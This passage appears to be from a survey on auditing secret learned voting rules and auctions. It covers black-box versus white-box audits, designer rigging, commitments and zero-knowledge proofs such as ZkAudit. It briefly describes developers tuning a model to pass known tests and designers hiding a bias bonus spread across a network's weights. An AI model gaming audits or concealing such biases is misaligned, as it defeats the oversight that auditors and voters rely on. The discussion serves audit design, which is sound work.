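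Some properties follow from a network's architecture, whatever its weights. Curry and colleagues mention two networks related to RegretNet that are always truthful, although one works only with a single bidder and the other only with a single item. Li and colleagues' graph network treats all voters alike by design. To verify such properties, a checker needs to know the architecture and have some assurance that the operator really runs it, but does not need the weights.

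### How far queries can take an auditor

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send queries miss too much. They must guess which inputs matter, so they can easily overlook rare failures. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place. Auditors also can't examine a model separately from the filters around it, and the failures they report do little to help developers find the cause.

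One example from Casper and colleagues is a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can collect conversations in which it doesn't. With the weights, the auditor can also test whether the model's internal numbers reveal the user's politics. If they don't, that is much better evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander. An auditor could test in the same way whether a voting network keeps track of which row a ballot came from. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

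Their evidence comes mostly from image and language models, and they accept that black-box attacks on language models can compete with white-box ones. Because ballots are short, an auditor with unlimited queries to a voting network but no access to its weights could probably search for bad cases almost as well as one with the weights, but could not prove that none exist.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum for an audit because queries show how the actual system behaves, the same tests work on any kind of model, and the risks are lower than with deeper access. It does not settle when auditors need more access. No study seems to have shown that queries are enough in general.

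### When the designer is the manipulator

Baum (2024) points out in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that designers, not just participants, can rig an aggregator. They decide whose views count, how to measure those views and how to combine them. Several options for each decision may be ethically defensible, and a designer can work out which would produce the result she wants and then defend it on principle. Or she can ignore principle and use loaded questions or the equivalent of gerrymandering. Baum compares the outcome to a sham election, which gives authoritarian rulers an appearance of legitimacy. A summary from GCRI, the institute he directs, shows a ballot from Nazi Germany's 1938 referendum on annexing Austria, with a larger circle for "Yes" than for "No".

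Baum writes about AI systems that take their ethics from society's values. Few such systems exist outside research, and he doesn't discuss secret weights. But secrecy would help a designer who rigs the way votes are combined. In the earlier case, Y beats X by 2.0 points to 1.9. A hidden bonus of 0.15 for X would reverse that result and leave lopsided elections unchanged. Outsiders who saw only the winners would have trouble telling the bonus from an ordinary quirk of the network. If they could send queries, they could swap the two candidates' columns in a close profile and check whether the winner switched too.

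Publishing the weights would expose a bonus like this in a simple model. In a network with millions of weights, a designer could spread the bonus across so many of them that nobody would find it by reading them, and checkers would have to run tests. Checkers also can't learn from the weights who was allowed to vote or how the questions were worded, and it may be easier to cheat there.

### Showing the weights only to auditors

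An operator can withhold the weights from participants and still let auditors examine them. Casper and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Auditors can send programs to the operator's servers, which run them on the model and return the results without letting anyone copy the weights. Or auditors can work on the operator's premises, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, like those in financial auditing, can discourage leaks.

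Participants learn nothing from this arrangement unless something leaks. Remote access carries some risk because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from certain intermediate results. The public can rely on the audit only as far as the auditor is trustworthy. The audit also doesn't establish that the operator runs the audited model on the day of the vote.

Casper and colleagues do not say what such audits cost. The voluntary external audits of leading AI systems that they knew of in January 2024 involved queries and limited background information. No operator of a learned voting rule or auction seems to have arranged an external audit with access to the weights.

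Trusted insiders sometimes leak secrets. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) retells how Goethe sold the rights to one of his poems. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and invited his publisher to make an offer. The lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount.

### Committing before the vote and publishing afterwards

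Secrecy also lets an operator change the rule after seeing the ballots. To rule this out, she can publish a cryptographic commitment before voting starts, which is a short string calculated from the weights and a random number. It doesn't reveal the weights, and she can't practically find other weights that match it. After the vote she publishes the weights and the random number, and anyone can check that they produce the same string. If she also publishes the ballots, anyone can rerun the count. If the rule involves a lottery, she also has to fix the source of randomness in advance.

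During the vote, a manipulator knows no more than she would under full secrecy, but afterwards she has full access to the network. This works well if the operator uses the network only once. If the operator reuses it, or retrains it towards the same objective, voters in the next election have nearly white-box access. The commitment proves that the operator fixed the rule before the vote, but not that the rule was fair, and checkers find any faults only after the result is in.

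An ordinary computer should take about a second or less to compute a commitment to 10 million weights, but no operator of a learned aggregator is known to have made one.

### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that she did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers she used. She commits to the weights as before, but never publishes them. When she announces the winner, she attaches a proof that the committed weights, applied to the ballots, produce that result.

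*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended this to training. Using its system, ZkAudit, the operator first proves that she trained the committed weights on a committed dataset. An outsider can then propose a test of the weights or data, and the operator returns the answer with a proof that she ran the test honestly. The test could check, for example, whether a social media company is suppressing certain posts.

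Auditing a simple recommender system cost as little as \$10, and auditing an image classifier as little as \$108. Nearly all of that cost comes from producing the proofs. Producing a proof for one training step on one image took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, while checking it took about a hundredth of a second.

Proving a single decision can take less computation than proving a training run. For small models that use tabular data, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports that producing a proof took less than a second and checking one took 135 to 327 milliseconds. It also considers proving only a random sample of decisions, which reduces the computation. If a rating site proved 1% of its decisions, each false decision would have a 99% chance of going undetected. That risk might be acceptable for a site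 that makes thousands of decisions a day, but not for an election.

ZkAudit reveals the architecture, which helps an attacker build a surrogate, and it doesn't detect false examples in the training data. Test answers can also leak useful information to manipulators. An outsider who could request any test might ask for the most profitable ballot in a given profile, and would get it with a proof. An operator who wants to keep such information from manipulators therefore has to limit which tests she answers.

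Canetti and colleagues go further in theory, showing that a seller can commit to a hidden auction, prove that bidders have no reason to lie, run it and prove that the outcome is correct, without a trusted third party. Bidders submit their bids as usual. The guarantees rest on standard assumptions about which calculations are too hard to do. But the seller needs a proof of truthfulness before she can give a zero-knowledge version of it, so a learned auction would face the same size limits that Guo and colleagues ran into. Nobody seems to have measured the computing resources that the combination would need.

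Researchers are beginning to formalise and prototype zero-knowledge proofs of training, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), but no deployed learned aggregator is known to use them.

Even a perfect proof can't hide what people can infer from the results. Canetti and colleagues mention a family of mechanisms that weight some participants' interests more heavily than others'. Anyone who sees the reports and outcome of a single run of such a mechanism can work out all the weights.
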